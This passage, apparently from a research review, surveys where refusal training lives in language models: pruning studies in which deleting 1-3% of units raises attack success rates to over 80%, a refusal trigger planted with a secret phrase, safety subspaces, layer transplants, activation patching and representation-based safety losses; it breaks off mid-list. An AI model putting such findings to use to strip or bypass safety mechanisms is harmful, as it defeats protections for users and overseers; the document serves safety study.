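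To test the hypothesis, Li and Kim compared a model's activations on a harmful request alone with its activations on the same request followed by the opening of a refusal or of a compliant answer. The activations for the request alone were closer to the refusal version in models with safety training, and closer to the compliant version in models trained only to follow instructions. Li and Kim call this evidence necessary but not sufficient. Even a simple choice between two options may also need more than a small number of units, because recognising harm in an unfamiliar request takes broad knowledge.

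Their count is more direct evidence. They scored whole MLP neurons and the matching channels in attention by how much each one's activation varied over a text, multiplied by the squared size of its outgoing weights. They scored each unit on safety text and on ordinary text, then ranked the units by the difference. Removing the 1.3% of units in Llama 2 7B that were most specific to safety raised the attack success rate from 18% to 84% without a system prompt, but only from 3% to 19% with one. Average accuracy on the six kinds of question that Wei and colleagues used fell from 58.3% to 56.9%. In Llama 3 8B, removing 1.4% of units raised the attack success rate from 29% to 93% without a system prompt and from 2% to 80% with one, and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 57.6%.

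Li and Kim also classed 13.3% of the units in Llama 2 as critical to general ability alone and 14.8% as redundant, leaving about 71% in a mixed group that serves both safety and general ability. In Llama 3, the mixed group is about 85%. They assigned units to this group by elimination, so they did not show that each one matters to refusal. Still, the small figure in their results covers only the units that serve safety and little else, and refusal may depend on far more of the model.

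In SafeSeek, Yu and colleagues searched Llama 3.1 8B for the attention heads and MLP neurons that together carry its safety. Deleting the ones they found, 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons, raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 0.8% to 96.9% on requests like those used in the search, and from 7.9% to 81.5% on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell from 69.7% to 64.2%.

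Even in this one model, the measured size of the safety-carrying part depended on whether the search covered neurons or attention heads. When Yu and colleagues searched only for neurons, deleting 0.32% of them raised ASR to 96.1%, with the same loss on MMLU. When they searched only for heads, they had to delete 8.89%, or about 91 of the model's 1,024 heads. This raised ASR only to 60.2% and lowered the MMLU score by 10.4 points. Whole heads seem to be a poor unit for isolating refusal, perhaps because each one has several functions.

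Yu and colleagues also kept a small circuit, with 0.32% of the heads and 1.38% of the neurons, and deleted everything else. The attack success rate (ASR) was 0%, which they take as proof that the circuit is enough to produce refusal. But a network that has lost almost all its parts may be unable to write a harmful answer, which would also give an ASR of 0%. They make this point about another of their experiments, where attacks failed because the model had collapsed.

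Another of their experiments suggests that safety is not the only behavior that depends on a small share of a model's neurons. They trained the same model to refuse whenever a secret phrase appeared. Deleting 0.42% of its neurons cut the refusal rate on prompts with the phrase from 100% to 0.4% on new data and left general ability nearly unchanged. Narrow habits that fine-tuning adds may often depend on few neurons.

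According to Li and Kim, an earlier study by Chen and colleagues (2024) compared the activations of MLP neurons in models with and without safety training. Copying in the activations of about 5% of neurons restored most of the safety-trained model's refusals. This shows which activations are enough to restore refusal, whereas the deletion experiments show which parts refusal depends on.

The table lists these counts and two from *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models*, which uses a score called Expected Safety Impact.

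| Source | Model | Unit | Share | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Llama 2 7B chat | Weight entry | 2.4% | Removal | ASR from about 0% to 92% |
| Wei and colleagues | Llama 2 7B chat | Rank component | Under 2.5% | Removal | ASR from about 0% to about 70% |
| Chen and colleagues, as described by Li and Kim | Models with and without safety training | MLP neuron | About 5% | Copying activations | Most refusals restored |
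| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 2 7B chat | Matrix row or column | About 0.5% | Removal | ASR from 4% to 87% |
| Li and Kim | Llama 2 7B chat | MLP neuron or attention channel | 1.3% | Removal | ASR from 18% to 84% without a system prompt |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B chat | Attention head and neuron | 3.03% and 0.79% | Removal | ASR from 0.8% to 96.9% |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B chat | Attention head | 8.89% | Removal | ASR from 0.8% to 60.2% |
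| Yu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B chat | Neuron | 0.32% | Removal | ASR from 0.8% to 96.1% |
| *Towards Identification and Intervention* | Llama 3 8B chat | Weight entry | 1% | Random noise | ASR from 15% to 59% |
| *Towards Identification and Intervention* | Llama 3 8B base | Weight entry | 1% | Safety training | ASR from 41% to 5% |

### Why the percentages differ

The percentages differ partly because they are shares of different things. Attention heads make up only part of a model's weights, so 8.89% of the heads in Llama 3.1 8B is roughly 1% of all its weights. As a share of all weights, the largest figure among the deletions is no larger than several of the others.

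Estimates also differ because researchers use different cutoffs. Li and Kim explain that Zhao and colleagues look for the smallest set whose removal noticeably weakens refusal. Li and Kim instead look for the largest set they can remove while keeping general ability roughly steady. For Llama 2 7B, the first approach gives about 0.4% and the second gives 1.3%, and both figures could be right.

How a model is tested can matter even more than how many units are removed. After Li and Kim removed 1.3% of the units in a Llama 2 model, it answered 84% of harmful requests without a system prompt and 19% with one. Someone who tested it only with a system prompt might conclude that these units contributed little to safety. Researchers also judged answers differently. Wei and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Li and Kim looked for characteristic words or phrases, while Yu and colleagues used another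 model to judge whether the answer was harmful.

The type of intervention also matters. *Towards Identification and Intervention* applied Zhao and colleagues' method to Llama 3 8B but added random noise to the top 1% of weights instead of switching neurons off. ASR on HarmBench rose only from 15.3% to 28.5%, whereas Zhao and colleagues' deletions in the same model had raised ASR by more than 60 points on their tests. As with SNIP, testing with noise may understate the effectiveness of a ranking designed for deletions.

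There may also be no sharp boundary for any method to find. When *Towards Identification and Intervention* added noise to the weights it ranked highest in the same model, ASR was 42.4% with 0.1% of the weights disturbed, 56.2% with 0.5%, 59.1% with 1% and 62.0% with 5%. More than half of the total rise came from the first 0.1%, and each further weight added less, so any figure for the size of the part that carries safety depends on where the researcher sets the cutoff.

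### Finding weights in order to tune them

Expected Safety Impact also gives a way to choose which weights to train. If S is the average safety rating of a model's answers to harmful requests, and a weight's standard deviation, σ, serves as an estimate of how far training is likely to move it, the score is

Expected Safety Impact = |σ × ∂S/∂w|

A weight with a gradient of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.01 scores 0.02. One with a gradient of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 0.05, so it ranks higher despite its smaller gradient.

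Wei and colleagues' SNIP scores measure how a weight affects the probability of fixed refusal texts. S is instead based on ratings of answers that the model writes itself, so it can capture a weight's role in making answers safe however they are worded. Choosing a single token is an abrupt step with no usable gradient, so the method uses Gumbel-softmax to replace each chosen token with a smooth blend of possible tokens. It passes these blends to Llama Guard 3, the network that rates the answers, and traces the gradient from the rating back to the weights.

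*Towards Identification and Intervention* (Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, July 2026) reports tests on three base models without explicit safety training. The tests trained only the top-scoring 1% of weights, for 100 steps on safety examples. In Llama 3 8B, this lowered the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench from 41.2% to 5.2%. Training a random 1% on the same examples lowered it only to 32.7%, and training neurons chosen by Zhao and colleagues' method lowered it to 17.0%. Training the top-scoring weights cut ASR by at least 65% of its starting value in every combination of the three models, two training sets and two tests.

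These results show where a small amount of training can quickly install refusal, but ordinary safety training can change every weight and may put it elsewhere. Training other parts of the model might also work. When Li and Kim trained only the 20% of units they judged redundant in the original 7-billion-weight Llama, the model learned to follow instructions about as well as with full training, but they did not test its safety.

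Some of the relevant weights seem to matter even before safety training. Adding noise to the top-scoring 1% of weights in the base version of Qwen2.5 14B raised the attack success rate from 55.1% to 78.5%. Parts of the mechanism behind refusal may come from general training, like the detector in the invented network, and safety training may only connect them.

### Does safety have a subspace of its own?

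In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked whether any subspace, or set of directions, encodes only safety. If one existed, developers could filter out the part of later fine-tuning that harms safety and keep the rest. The researchers tested five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion weights. For each, they subtracted the base model's weights from the chat model's, decomposed the result into rank components, and took the strongest directions as a candidate safety subspace. Chat training teaches much besides safety, so they also built a candidate from base models they had fine-tuned only on safe answers.

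They then fine-tuned the models further on mathematics problems, on harmful answers, or on a mixture in which a fifth of the examples were harmful. When they kept only the part of each weight change inside the candidate subspace, they found that changes from harmful training were no more concentrated there than changes from mathematical training. But keeping the subspace's directions preserved more of both the gain in mathematics and the increase in harmfulness than keeping random directions did. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model's behaviour as a whole is sensitive to changes in these directions.

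Removing the candidate subspace from the mixed update was no more selective, since it reduced mathematical ability more than removing random directions did, without a larger drop in harmfulness. In Qwen2.5 3B, letting more of the mixed update through raised accuracy in mathematics from 0.63 to 0.69 and harmfulness from 1.49 to 1.83 on a scale of 1 to 5. Even the unfiltered update raised harmfulness only from 1.47 to 1.99 in this model, so a modest selective effect would be hard to see.

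Perhaps some other subspace holds safety. To look for one, Ponkshe and colleagues measured how much the strongest directions of different updates overlap. If the columns of Q₁ and Q₂ are perpendicular unit directions that span two subspaces with k₁ and k₂ dimensions, the overlap is

overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The overlap is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they are identical. Two random ten-dimensional subspaces of a hundred-dimensional space have an expected overlap of 0.1.

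Chat training and harmful fine-tuning push safety in opposite directions, so if safety had its own subspace, their updates should overlap strongly there. All the updates overlapped more than chance, but in the chat models the mathematical and harmful updates overlapped most, possibly because both started from the same chat model and used similar training, whereas the chat update came from the developer's own, much larger training run. That would not explain the models trained only on safe answers, where the mathematical update overlapped most with the safety update. Ponkshe and colleagues found the same overall pattern in a model trained with direct preference optimisation, and no single layer separated safety from general learning.

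They also compared activations on mathematics problems with activations on two sets of harmful prompts. The harmful sets did not consistently overlap more with each other than with the mathematics problems. This is compatible with the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found, because the overlap measure considers the directions that account for most of the activations' size, and a direction can separate two groups perfectly while accounting for very little of it. For example, all activations might range from −10 to 10 along one direction, while along another they are always 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. Both groups would then share the same main direction, even though the second direction separates them completely.

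A similar difference explains most of the apparent conflict with the pruning studies. Ponkshe and colleagues took the strongest directions of safety training without first subtracting those that general ability also uses. Wei and colleagues got a consistent result when they skipped that subtraction: removing the strongest safety component from each matrix reduced Llama 2 to guessing. They isolated safety only after subtracting the utility directions, and what remained could be too weak to appear among the strongest directions of an update.

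The two groups also meant different things by where safety sits. Wei and colleagues removed parts of a finished model to find what its refusals depend on. Ponkshe and colleagues studied the changes that training makes and asked whether a filter could separate harmful changes from useful ones. Refusal could depend on a few weights even if harmful fine-tuning can get around them by changing others.

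The main disagreement is over how cleanly safety separates from a model's other abilities. Yu and colleagues describe safety circuits as structurally distinct from those for general ability, yet deleting the safety circuits they found lowered the model's MMLU score by 5.5 points, and Li and Kim placed most units in the mixed group. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is not linearly separable, but their tests do not establish this, because they concentrate on dominant directions and would miss a small, specialised remainder. A more direct test would be to build the filter from the safety directions left after subtracting the utility directions, apply it to the mixed update, and measure whether harmfulness falls faster than mathematical ability.

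## Which layers and modules does refusal training rely on, and why?

Refusal depends on a few per cent of a model's weights, but that figure does not show which layers those weights are in, or whether they belong to attention or to the MLPs. In August 2026, Zong and colleagues looked for them by copying weights between models, and their results point to layers about a third of the way up. A month later, in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) measured activations in models trained to refuse in different ways and found the strongest signs of refusal in much later layers.

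### Copying refusal into another model

Zong and colleagues used two pairs of models. In the Qwen pair, the recipient is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a 28-layer reasoning model, and the donor is RealSafe-R1-7B, the same model after safety training on about 15,000 examples. In the Llama pair, the recipient is the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, and the donor is the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 after fine-tuning on safety data. A transplant from this donor may therefore bring general instruction-following as well as safety.

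The prompts came from TwinPrompt, SGXSTest and AdvBench, three collections of harmful requests. For each pair and collection, the researchers kept 30 requests that the donor refused and the recipient answered, so the recipient starts at 0 refusals and a perfect transplant would bring it to 30. They read all the answers themselves. The table gives the number of refusals.

| Weights copied | Qwen pair, TwinPrompt | Qwen pair, SGXSTest | Qwen pair, AdvBench | Llama pair, TwinPrompt | Llama pair, SGXSTest | Llama pair, AdvBench |
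|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| MLP, all layers | 19 | 17 | 27 | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| Both, first half of layers | 8 | 11 | 10 | 18 | 2 | 10 |
| Both, second half of layers | 9 | 11 | 18 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In every comparison, copying the MLP weights produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as copying the attention weights. On a larger set of 100 requests, tested only on the Qwen pair, the hybrid with copied MLP weights refused 61 and the one with copied attention weights refused 8.

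But the MLP matrices also hold about seven times as many weights as the attention matrices in the Qwen models, and about four times as many in the Llama models. Attention transferred more refusals per copied weight than the MLPs did on two of the three Qwen sets, though it transferred none on two of the Llama sets. This may help explain why *Towards Identification and Intervention*, which scores weights one at a time, found the highest safety scores in attention's value matrices.

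Some refusals need both the MLPs and attention. In the Llama pair on SGXSTest, the MLPs alone produced 4 refusals and attention alone produced none, so at least 26 of the donor's 30 refusals could not be produced by either module alone. The MLP weights also produced unwanted refusals. In the Qwen pair, the MLP hybrid refused 33 of 100 harmless requests selected in the same way, while the attention hybrid refused 2.

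When Zong and colleagues added the donor's MLP layers in blocks of four, the block covering layers 8 to 11 came first in all six searches. The margins were tiny, which makes this agreement less impressive. In the Qwen pair, this block alone produced 7 refusals on TwinPrompt, against 6 for the next best, and 10 on AdvBench, against 9. On SGXSTest it tied with four other blocks at 3. In the Llama pair it produced 2, 0 and 1 refusals on the three sets. Ties went to the block that gave more safe answers that were not refusals.

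The results on the set of 100 requests are more reliable, but they don't make the best block much clearer. Copying layers 8 to 11 produced 13 refusals, copying layers 20 to 23 produced 11, and copying each of the other blocks produced 4 to 8. Copying the whole second half of the Qwen model produced 44 refusals and copying the first half produced 24, even though the first half contains layers 8 to 11. Most of the transferable refusal in this pair therefore sits outside the best single block.

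The Llama pair provides the strongest evidence against a single location. On TwinPrompt, copying the eight blocks one at a time produced 3 refusals in total, while copying them together produced 21. On AdvBench, the figures were 1 and 17. Most of the effect appears only when several blocks are present at once, as it would if each block performed one step in a sequence.

Adding a block sometimes lowered the number of refusals, but only two of the drops were large. In the Qwen pair on TwinPrompt, refusals rose to 24 with six blocks and fell to 19 when the seventh and last was added. In the Llama pair on SGXSTest, they fell from 8 to 4. In the other three sequences, refusals fell by only one or two, which could be chance because the models' outputs are partly random. Adding layers within the favoured block of the Qwen pair also lowered refusals at one point. On AdvBench, layer 8 alone produced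 6 refusals, layers 8 and 9 together produced 2, and all four layers produced 10. A donor layer may work badly when it receives activations from recipient layers it wasn't trained with.

### Following refusal through the activations

Nguyen and colleagues trained three base models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B, with three output-supervised methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, reasoning-augmented fine-tuning and odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). In reasoning-augmented fine-tuning, the training examples explain why a request is safe or harmful before answering it. ORPO uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers but, unlike DPO, needs no reference copy of the model. The first two methods used 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. ORPO needed paired answers, so it used a different set of 11,179 prompts, and its differences from the other two methods may partly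 come from the data.

One measure of how strongly a layer represents refusal is the length of its refusal direction, computed from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless requests, divided by the average length of the layer's activations. After supervised fine-tuning and after ORPO, this relative length peaked in layers 22 to 27 of Llama's 32 and layers 22 to 30 of Qwen's 36, then declined. After training with reasoning, it rose gradually through both models. In Gemma, the direction after ORPO was instead longest in the late layers.

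Nguyen and colleagues describe these peaks as mid-network, but layers 22 to 27 of Llama are roughly 70% to 85% of the way up. The transplant study also uses "mid-network" for layers 8 to 11, which are about 25% to 40% of the way up.

Relative length can also fall after its peak because the activations grow, even if later layers don't weaken the signal. If the refusal direction has length 4 where activations have length 20, its relative length is 0.2. If the activations then grow to length 40 while the refusal direction's length stays at 4, the relative length falls to 0.1.

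They interpret the gradual rise as a sign that reasoning spreads refusal out, but other results in the same study conflict with this. When they tested individual MLPs and attention heads in the Llama model trained with reasoning, the MLP in layer 31 had an effect of 0.90, on a scale where 1 means replacing its activation removes the whole difference between a harmful and a harmless request. In Gemma after ordinary fine-tuning or ORPO, all the tested parts had similar effects, between 0.24 and 0.47. So refusal can build up gradually across layers and still depend heavily on one MLP, and ordinary output supervision can produce a fairly even spread.

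ORPO gave the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in all three models on both attack collections, so the gradual profile did not coincide with the best protection either. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, ASR in Llama was 21.8% after ORPO, 45.3% after training with reasoning and 47.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. The ORPO models also refused about a third of the harmless requests that were written to resemble harmful ones.

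Nguyen and colleagues measured causal effects with activation patching. They ran a model on a harmful request, replaced the residual stream at one layer with the stream from a harmless request, and measured how far the balance between refusal and compliance tokens shifted. The effect peaked in late layers for every model and method, partly because a model computes its next-token probabilities from the last layer's stream alone, so replacing that stream must reproduce the result for the harmless request. How the effect changes from layer to layer is more informative. In Llama, after ordinary fine-tuning and after ORPO, it was smallest at layer 12 and then rose.

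### How both answers can be right

Transplants, the length of the refusal direction and patching measure different things, so one mechanism can give three different answers.

In a hypothetical ten-layer model, safety training changes only layer 3. When a request is harmful, that layer adds a signal of size 1 along the refusal direction. Layers 4 to 7, which training left alone, each multiply the signal by 1.5, so it reaches about 5. Layer 9 responds to the signal by raising the probability that the reply begins with a refusal. Transplanting weights between the models from before and after safety training identifies layer 3, because no other weights differ. However, the signal is largest after layer 7, and it is layer 9 that acts directly on the first word of the reply.

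In another experiment consistent with this, Nguyen and colleagues added the refusal direction to the activations of the Gemma model trained with reasoning. Adding it in layers 22 to 26, where its relative length was high, lowered ASR on WildJailbreak from 36.0% to 17.2%. Adding it in the later layers with the largest patching effects lowered ASR only from 38.0% to 32.8%. Adding the direction earlier may have more effect because more layers can still respond to it. The earlier addition was also more effective in Qwen after ordinary fine-tuning, but accuracy on general knowledge questions fell from 59% to 30%, so damage to the model may explain part of that result.

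The low point at layer 12 in Llama is harder to explain. If layers 8 to 11 write the refusal signal, replacing the residual stream just above them should have a large effect. The effect might be small if the signal is still at the request's tokens at that depth and the patch changes only the last token. Later attention heads could then move the signal to the last token, as Chu and colleagues found when they traced harm detection. This explanation remains untested because no one has run the transplants and the activation measurements on the same trained model. Nguyen and colleagues also tested individual MLPs and heads only in the five layers with the largest patching effects, so they would have missed a decisive MLP in layers 8 to 11.

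### Small changes that build on existing abilities

Two studies from 2024 help explain why safety training can work without rebuilding a model. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues trained a small transformer on an artificial language in which certain combinations of task and topic counted as unsafe. They then taught it to answer unsafe inputs with an empty response, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO or unlearning (which also lowers the probability of the unwanted answer). They repeated their measurements on Llama models where possible.

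If W is an MLP matrix before safety training and ΔW is the change, the trained layer turns an input x into

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔWx

Jain and colleagues found that ΔW responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones. Its output lay mostly along directions in which W had produced little output, and a few directions accounted for most of its effect.

A two-number example shows why such a small change can be enough. Suppose a layer receives one number for how strongly a request matches a topic and another for how harmful it is, and originally passes on only the first. Safety training changes one weight so that the layer also passes on half of the second. A harmless input of (1, 0) still gives (1, 0), but a harmful input of (1, 1), which used to give (1, 0), now gives (1, 0.5), and later layers can use the second number to refuse. The change lowers the loss on harmful requests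 without raising it on ordinary ones. It has no effect when earlier layers fail to detect the harm, and Jain and colleagues found that successful attacks produced activations much like those of safe inputs.

The weight analysis focused on the last two layers of the small model, where safe and unsafe inputs were furthest apart, so it does not show that training changes late layers most. The Llama comparison is between base and chat models, which differ in much more than safety.

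Small changes can also suppress a behaviour while leaving the weights that produce it in place. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024), DPO training lowered the average toxicity score of GPT-2 medium, an older 24-layer model, from 0.453 to 0.208. The MLP neurons that promote toxic words hardly changed, and their weight vectors before and after training had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Small shifts in many earlier neurons added up to an offset in the residual stream that made the toxic neurons less active. Making a handful of those neurons easier to activate returned toxicity to its old level.

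Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, found that lower activation of toxic neurons explains only part of DPO's reduction in toxicity. They took models from before DPO and set the 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity to their post-DPO activations. This reproduced 24% of the reduction in GPT-2 medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. In every model, slightly more than half of the neurons shifted away from toxicity and the others shifted towards it, so the reduction was the difference between two large, opposing totals.

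DPO may act differently on refusal than on toxic language, but these results are evidence against a general rule that output supervision concentrates its effects in a few neurons. They also show that a widely spread change can be fragile. In GPT-2, the offset was spread across many neurons, but it only bypassed the toxic ones, and changing a few of those was enough to undo it.

### From a repeated first word to a single direction

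Output supervision may also concentrate refusal in a few directions. The argument starts with some tokens providing much more training signal than others. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) notes that even a model without safety training tends to continue a refusal once the reply has begun as one, so the later tokens add little training signal. For a target token with probability p, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's score has size 1 − p. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05 and a later word 0.98, the gradient's size is 0.95 for the first word and 0.02 for the later one.

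*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) argues that supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO concentrate gradients on early tokens, partly because those tokens influence every later prediction. This pattern is not inevitable, since *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety and reports that their output probabilities stay far from the base model's throughout the reply to a safety prompt. Even a training signal that comes mostly from the first word could change weights throughout the model, because the model uses the same weights for every token.

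Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, goes from the first word to the refusal direction, using a 1-billion-weight model from the OLMo 2 family. The model scores each possible next token by multiplying its last activation, h, by an output vector for that token. If a refusal should begin with token r, the gradient of the loss with respect to h is

g = Up − uᵣ

where uᵣ is the output vector for r, U holds the output vectors of all the tokens, and p lists their predicted probabilities. Up is therefore the average output vector, weighted by the model's predictions. Training moves h against the gradient, towards the vector for the refusal's first word and away from the average of what the model expected.

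When every refusal in the training data starts with "I", every example's gradient contains the same vector, uᵣ. The gradients then point in much the same direction, as long as the predictions do not vary too much between requests and the average does not cancel uᵣ.

Labunets makes this precise with a table of targets, E, which has one row per refusal and one column per token. Each row contains a 1 under the refusal's first token and zeros elsewhere. The columns never overlap, so the squared singular values of E are just the numbers of refusals that start with each token. They add up to the number of refusals, N, which gives

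stable rank of E = N / (count of the most common first token)

If all 80 refusals start the same way, the stable rank is 80/80 = 1. If 60 start with "I" and 20 with "Sorry", it is 80/60, or about 1.3. If 16 different openings each appear five times, it is 80/5 = 16.

The gradients of a real model also depend on its predictions and output vectors, so their stable rank can differ from that of E. Backpropagation to an earlier layer can change the stable rank again, because the gradients pass through a matrix that describes how small changes at that layer affect later activations. If every request shared one such matrix, the stable rank could rise or fall by at most a factor of κ², where κ is the matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. In a transformer the matrix differs from request to request, so Labunets measured the change directly. From layer 15 back to layer 7, the stable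 rank of the gradients roughly doubled, and varied openings still gave higher values than uniform ones.

Training changes activations only by changing weights, so Labunets took one very small training step on each example, recorded how the activations moved, and restored the weights. The movements had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, close to those of the refusal signal, which Labunets measured by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the activation on each harmful one. At layer 7, the main direction of movement had an average cosine similarity of 0.56 with the refusal direction.

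That similarity does not prove that refusal training created the direction. The measurements come from a finished model, which may already use the refusal direction to choose its first word. If so, a training step that changes the first word would move activations along that direction, however that direction originated. Training the model towards random English openings moved activations along roughly the same line, but the opposite way.

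A fine-tuning experiment gives better causal evidence. Labunets paired 40 harmless chemistry questions with refusals that used 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens, and trained a copy of the model on each version. Labunets stopped training each copy once it refused at least 60% of the questions, to keep the comparison fair. More varied first tokens gave the refusal signal a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction from the activations then reduced refusals by less.

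The copies all started from a model that had already learned to refuse. The test removed only one direction, which came from the same questions used for testing. A signal spread over three directions might survive removal no better than a signal in one direction if all three were removed. The derivation covers supervised fine-tuning but not DPO or RLHF.

In one step of plain gradient descent, each example changes a weight matrix in proportion to g xᵀ, where x is the input to the matrix and g is the gradient at its output. If all the examples share the same g, the total change is g times a combination of the inputs, which has rank one. This update can still alter every entry in the matrix, so uniform refusals could make safety low-rank without confining it to a few entries. In practice the rank can be higher, because optimisers such as Adam rescale each entry separately and training adds up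 many steps. This argument also doesn't explain why refusal would favour MLPs or layers 8 to 11.

### Why a sparse update is not sparse safety

By contrast, reinforcement learning and preference methods often change few entries in a weight matrix, but the change has a high rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found that in four models trained with such methods, the change to each matrix had on average more than 99% of the highest possible rank. But ordinary rank counts even very weak directions, so a few strong ones could still account for most of the change.

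These sparse updates change many more weights than the small sets that pruning identifies as safety-critical. In Tulu 3 8B, DPO changed 18.6% of the weights, or about 1.5 billion. That is roughly six times the share that Wei and colleagues called safety-critical in Llama 2. Supervised fine-tuning changes far more weights than DPO, yet refusal in Llama 2's chat models, which went through it, depends on that same small share. The size of an update therefore doesn't show how many weights refusal depends on, since refusal can rely on few weights after a dense update or on many that a sparse update left unchanged.

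The number of weights that change also depends on factors unrelated to safety, such as rounding. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports that gradients in reinforcement learning are dense, and cites a finding that training entirely in 32-bit numbers removes the sparsity of weight updates. According to *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), *The Path Not Taken* also links the sparsity to small training steps and the structure a model has from general training. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) adds that reinforcement learning changes more weights as training continues.

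Mukherjee and colleagues attribute most of the sparsity to training on text close to what the model already writes. They found that penalising drift from the original model had little effect on how many weights changed. Lee and colleagues had suggested that this penalty explains why DPO makes small changes in every layer. It might still limit how far the weights move, but only indirectly, because it penalises differences in the models' outputs rather than in their weights.

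Which weights change is partly repeatable. In one comparison by Mukherjee and colleagues, two training runs with different random starts shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with about 37% expected by chance. *Sparsity Curse* reports that separate reinforcement learning runs, unlike supervised runs, do not converge on shared directions of change. These findings are compatible because two runs can change the same weight in opposite directions.

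Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated a DPO run, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The new model matched the model from the first run on 94% of its weights and scored slightly higher on average in tests of reasoning and knowledge. Updating those weights alone was therefore enough to match the first run's performance on these tests, none of which measured refusal.

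## Which weights can a hidden-state loss change?

A hidden-state loss can change only the weights that help to compute the activations it measures, whereas output supervision can change any weight in the model, because every weight helps to compute the output tokens. If researchers measure the loss at layer 20, for example, it cannot change layer 21 or any layer above it. Researchers also choose which weights to train. Some findings about where hidden-state training puts safety therefore follow from the set-up, while others need an experiment.

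### How far the gradient reaches

Take a network with three layers, each of which multiplies its input by a single weight:

h₁ = w₁x, h₂ = w₂h₁, y = w₃h₂

Here x is the input, h₁ and h₂ are activations, and y is the output. If x = 1, w₁ = 2, w₂ = 3 and w₃ = 1, then h₁ = 2 and h₂ = y = 6. One loss, ½y², pushes y towards zero, and another, ½h₂², pushes h₂ towards zero. The gradient for each weight is the product of the derivatives along the path from that weight to the loss.

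| Weight | Gradient of the output loss | Gradient of the hidden-state loss |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ | y × w₃ × w₂ × x = 18 | h₂ × w₂ × x = 18 |
| w₂ | y × w₃ × h₁ = 12 | h₂ × h₁ = 12 |
| w₃ | y × h₂ = 36 | 0 |

The hidden-state loss has no gradient for w₃ because changing w₃ does not change h₂. Likewise, in a transformer, the residual stream after layer k does not depend on later layers, so a loss on it has a gradient of exactly zero for every weight in those layers. Attention does not change this, because it never carries information from a later layer back to an earlier one.

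There are minor exceptions. Some models use the same matrix to encode input tokens and to score output tokens, so a change at the input also alters the output. Some optimisers shrink all trainable weights slightly at each step, whatever their gradients.

### Four losses

In the formulas below, x is a harmful text and z is a harmless text. The function h gives the original model's activation on a text, and h′ gives the activation of the copy being trained.

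Representation rerouting, the circuit-breaker method of Zou and colleagues, combines two terms:

rerouting = max(0, cos(h(x), h′(x)))

retain = ‖h′(z) − h(z)‖

total = α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting + α(t/2T) × retain

The cosine is 1 when two activations point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If the original activation is (3, 4), a new one of (4, 3) gives a rerouting loss of 0.96, and (−4, 3) gives 0. Length does not affect the cosine, so (−40, 30) also gives 0. Zou and colleagues observed that activations often grew much longer once the circuit breaker took effect. α sets the overall strength, t is the current training step, and T is the total number of steps. The rerouting term has nearly all the weight at first, and the two terms are weighted equally by the end.

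Llama 3 already refuses most harmful requests, so Zou and colleagues removed the requests from the harmful training examples and kept only the harmful answers. They also added refusals to the text whose activations should stay the same. They wanted to leave the existing refusal mechanism alone and add a second safeguard for when it fails.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) is an earlier method for removing hazardous knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it, at first under the name CUT. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, give the forget term of the version now in use, which goes with a retain term from the original paper:

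forget = ‖h′(x) − c × u‖²

retain = ‖h′(z) − h(z)‖²

total = forget + α × retain

The vector u is random, and c sets the length of the target activation. CUT's target was instead the original activation plus a multiple of the difference between two others. One came from a prompt telling the model it was a novice in a hazardous subject, and the other from a prompt telling it that it was an expert.

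RepNoise, by Rosati and colleagues, has three terms:

total = stability + α × noise − β × ascent

Stability is the ordinary token loss on harmless examples. Ascent is the token loss on harmful answers, which training raises because of the minus sign. Noise measures how far the activations on harmful answers are from Gaussian noise, by comparing samples of each. Rosati and colleagues compute the noise and ascent terms at every layer and average them. To get a token loss from an intermediate layer, they apply the model's final output matrix to that layer's activations. They also take the logarithm of the ascent term because it could otherwise dominate the total.

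It is unclear how much of RepNoise's training signal comes from the noise term. In the paper's equation, α multiplies the noise term and β multiplies the ascent term, but in its algorithm the two are swapped. The main experiments used α = 1 and β = 0.001, so the noise term's weight could be either value. The noise term does matter, because training with only the other two terms gave little protection against strong harmful retraining.

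RepBend, by Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, has four terms:

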